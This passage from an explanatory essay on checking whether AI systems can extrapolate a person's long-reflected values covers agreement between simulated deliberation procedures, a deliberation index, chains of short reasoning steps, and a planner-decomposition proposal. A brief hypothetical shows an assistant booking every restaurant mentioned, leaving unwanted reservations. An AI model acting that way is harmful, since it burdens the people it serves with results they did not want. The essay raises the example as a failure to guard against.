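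These tests work for any fact that someone can establish now, whether it would come up in the first week of reflection or the nine-hundredth year, but they do not cover future discoveries. Ruth's copies would have a thousand years of research on consciousness to draw on, and no test set contains the results of that research.

Kazeev and Phan want developers to treat accuracy and competence, along with honesty and lawfulness, as minimum requirements that not even extrapolated wishes could override. They do not offer accuracy and competence as a way to validate extrapolated values. Beyond those requirements, they would let AI systems adapt to different people's values instead of guessing at humanity's final ones.

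### Agreement between procedures

Developers can also have a model simulate Ruth's reflection in several ways and compare the results. This requires no held-out answer, so they can do it for any length of reflection. If the model predicts that she will condemn the experiments when she visits the farm first but accept them when she visits the hospital first, the question may have no determinate answer.

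Disagreement between procedures could also be noise. To check, developers would have to run each procedure many times and see whether results differ more between procedures than between repeated runs of the same one. Jang and colleagues did something similar when they compared debates with runs in which the simulated citizens never saw one another's arguments. The difference exceeded what they would expect from rerunning the same debate by the equivalent of about one person in every three groups of six.

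Agreement is harder to interpret because all the simulations may share an error. Jang and colleagues also started groups with everyone on one side, everyone on the other, or an even split. On six of seven policy questions, all three kinds of group ended up close together, sometimes with a majority for a position that nobody had held at the start. The model's own leaning is a more likely explanation than the existence of a single answer, because the groups tended to finish on the side that the model's simulated citizens had mostly chosen when first surveyed. On five of the seven questions, the results of a real national survey fell outside the range where the groups ended. That survey did not follow a deliberation, so it cannot prove the groups wrong, but it also doesn't support the idea that they had found the public's considered view.

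In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) warns against mistaking "convergence among the already-similar" for the reconciliation of different views. The paper covers 1,980 runs with groups of five simulated participants on subjects from 12 real citizens' assemblies. Before any discussion, the simulated participants' answers were only about a third as far apart as those of people in the assemblies.

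Flechtner also uses a score that does not depend on which conclusion is right. The Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies, measures whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. For each pair of members, let c be the correlation between their ratings of various considerations, and p the correlation between their rankings of policies. Then

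index = 1 − 2 × (average of |c − p| over all pairs)

If two members weigh the considerations similarly but rank the policies in opposite orders, |c − p| is large and the index falls. In the real assemblies, the index rose by about 0.10 during deliberation. In the simulated groups, it rose by about 0.03 when the models had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, but fell on some ethically contested subjects, such as begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner also describes a 2025 study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri, who compared 54 models' answers with those of 526 people who had finished deliberating. The models averaged 0.18 on the index, compared with 0.34 for the people.

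A high index would not show that a group was right. Five copies of Ruth with identical opinions would have c = 1 and p = 1 for every pair, and so score perfectly, even if they all made the same mistake. Starting the models with more varied opinions is not enough to fix this. In a small trial, Flechtner gave them profiles based on real participants' answers. This made the groups more diverse than the human assemblies, but the index did not improve.

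Checking whether procedures agree is therefore most useful for finding questions on which a model should not give Ruth a single answer. This works only if the model's simulations are accurate enough to show how her procedures differ, and developers can check that accuracy only for procedures that real people have followed.

### Chains of short steps

Another way to reach deep reflection is to divide it into steps short enough for someone to judge. Suppose Ruth would endorse each step with probability 0.95, and the steps are independent. The probability that she would endorse all of the first 20 is

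0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

For the chain of 20 steps to hold with a probability of 0.95, each step would need to hold with a probability of about 0.997. A thousand years at one step a week is about 52,000 steps, so for the same overall probability, each step could fail only about once in a million times.

The figure of 0.36 assumes that the steps fail independently. If every failure has the same cause, such as a habit of understating pain, the 20 steps might all succeed or fail together, and the chain would hold with probability 0.95. If no two steps ever fail in the same chain, the 20 risks of 5% add up to 100%, and the chain never holds. Testing single steps cannot distinguish these cases, so developers would have to follow real people through whole chains, for example by checking a model's predictions against Ruth's views every week for 20 weeks.

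The developers could continue for years, but eventually they would have no one to ask. Ruth can judge the first step, and Ruth after a week can judge the second. Judging step 40,000 would take a Ruth who had already thought for nearly 800 years, and no such person exists. Today's Ruth has not taken the earlier steps, and having the model simulate the later Ruth would mean using the model to check its own work. A success rate of 0.95 on the first few hundred steps therefore does not measure the rate on the rest.

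*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing a task into parts instead of successive steps. A highly capable planner model breaks a problem into parts that an AI system of roughly human ability can solve and judge. The planner then puts the parts back together. The part-to-complete generalization hypothesis is that if the solutions to the parts match human values, the complete solution will too.

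Their example shows how this can fail. An assistant has to book a restaurant that suits a group of friends. The task has three parts, each acceptable on its own: asking someone for their preferences, finding a restaurant everyone likes, and booking a table. If the assistant finds the shared restaurant first, it makes one booking. If it books every restaurant anyone mentions and only then looks for one that suits everybody, each part still works, but the friends end up with unwanted reservations.

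Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how a planner can combine the parts. They also recommend keeping the parts fairly demanding, because very simple parts leave more of the difficulty to the combination. For Ruth's question, the parts might be how much the pigs suffer, how many patients a treatment would save, and whether other methods exist. Even if she endorsed the answer to each, someone would still have to weigh the answers against one another, and her possible procedures are most likely to give different results at that step.

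The hypothesis can be tested where complete solutions have known answers. Mai and colleagues suggest having non-experts give feedback on parts of a specialist task and then evaluating the complete result, an experiment much like the first stand-in of Bowkis and colleagues. They acknowledge that the hypothesis still needs validation across subjects and levels of difficulty. Their training method also relies on a program that checks whether the complete solution is correct, and nobody could write such a program for Ruth's thousand-year view.

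Their proposal avoids the problem of judges who don't exist. The human-level system that judges the parts gets regular updates from living people, so it follows their values as those values change. But the planner would then apply people's current values to complicated problems. If Ruth changed her mind about pigs in ten years, the system could learn that from her then, but it could not check in advance what she would think after a thousand years.
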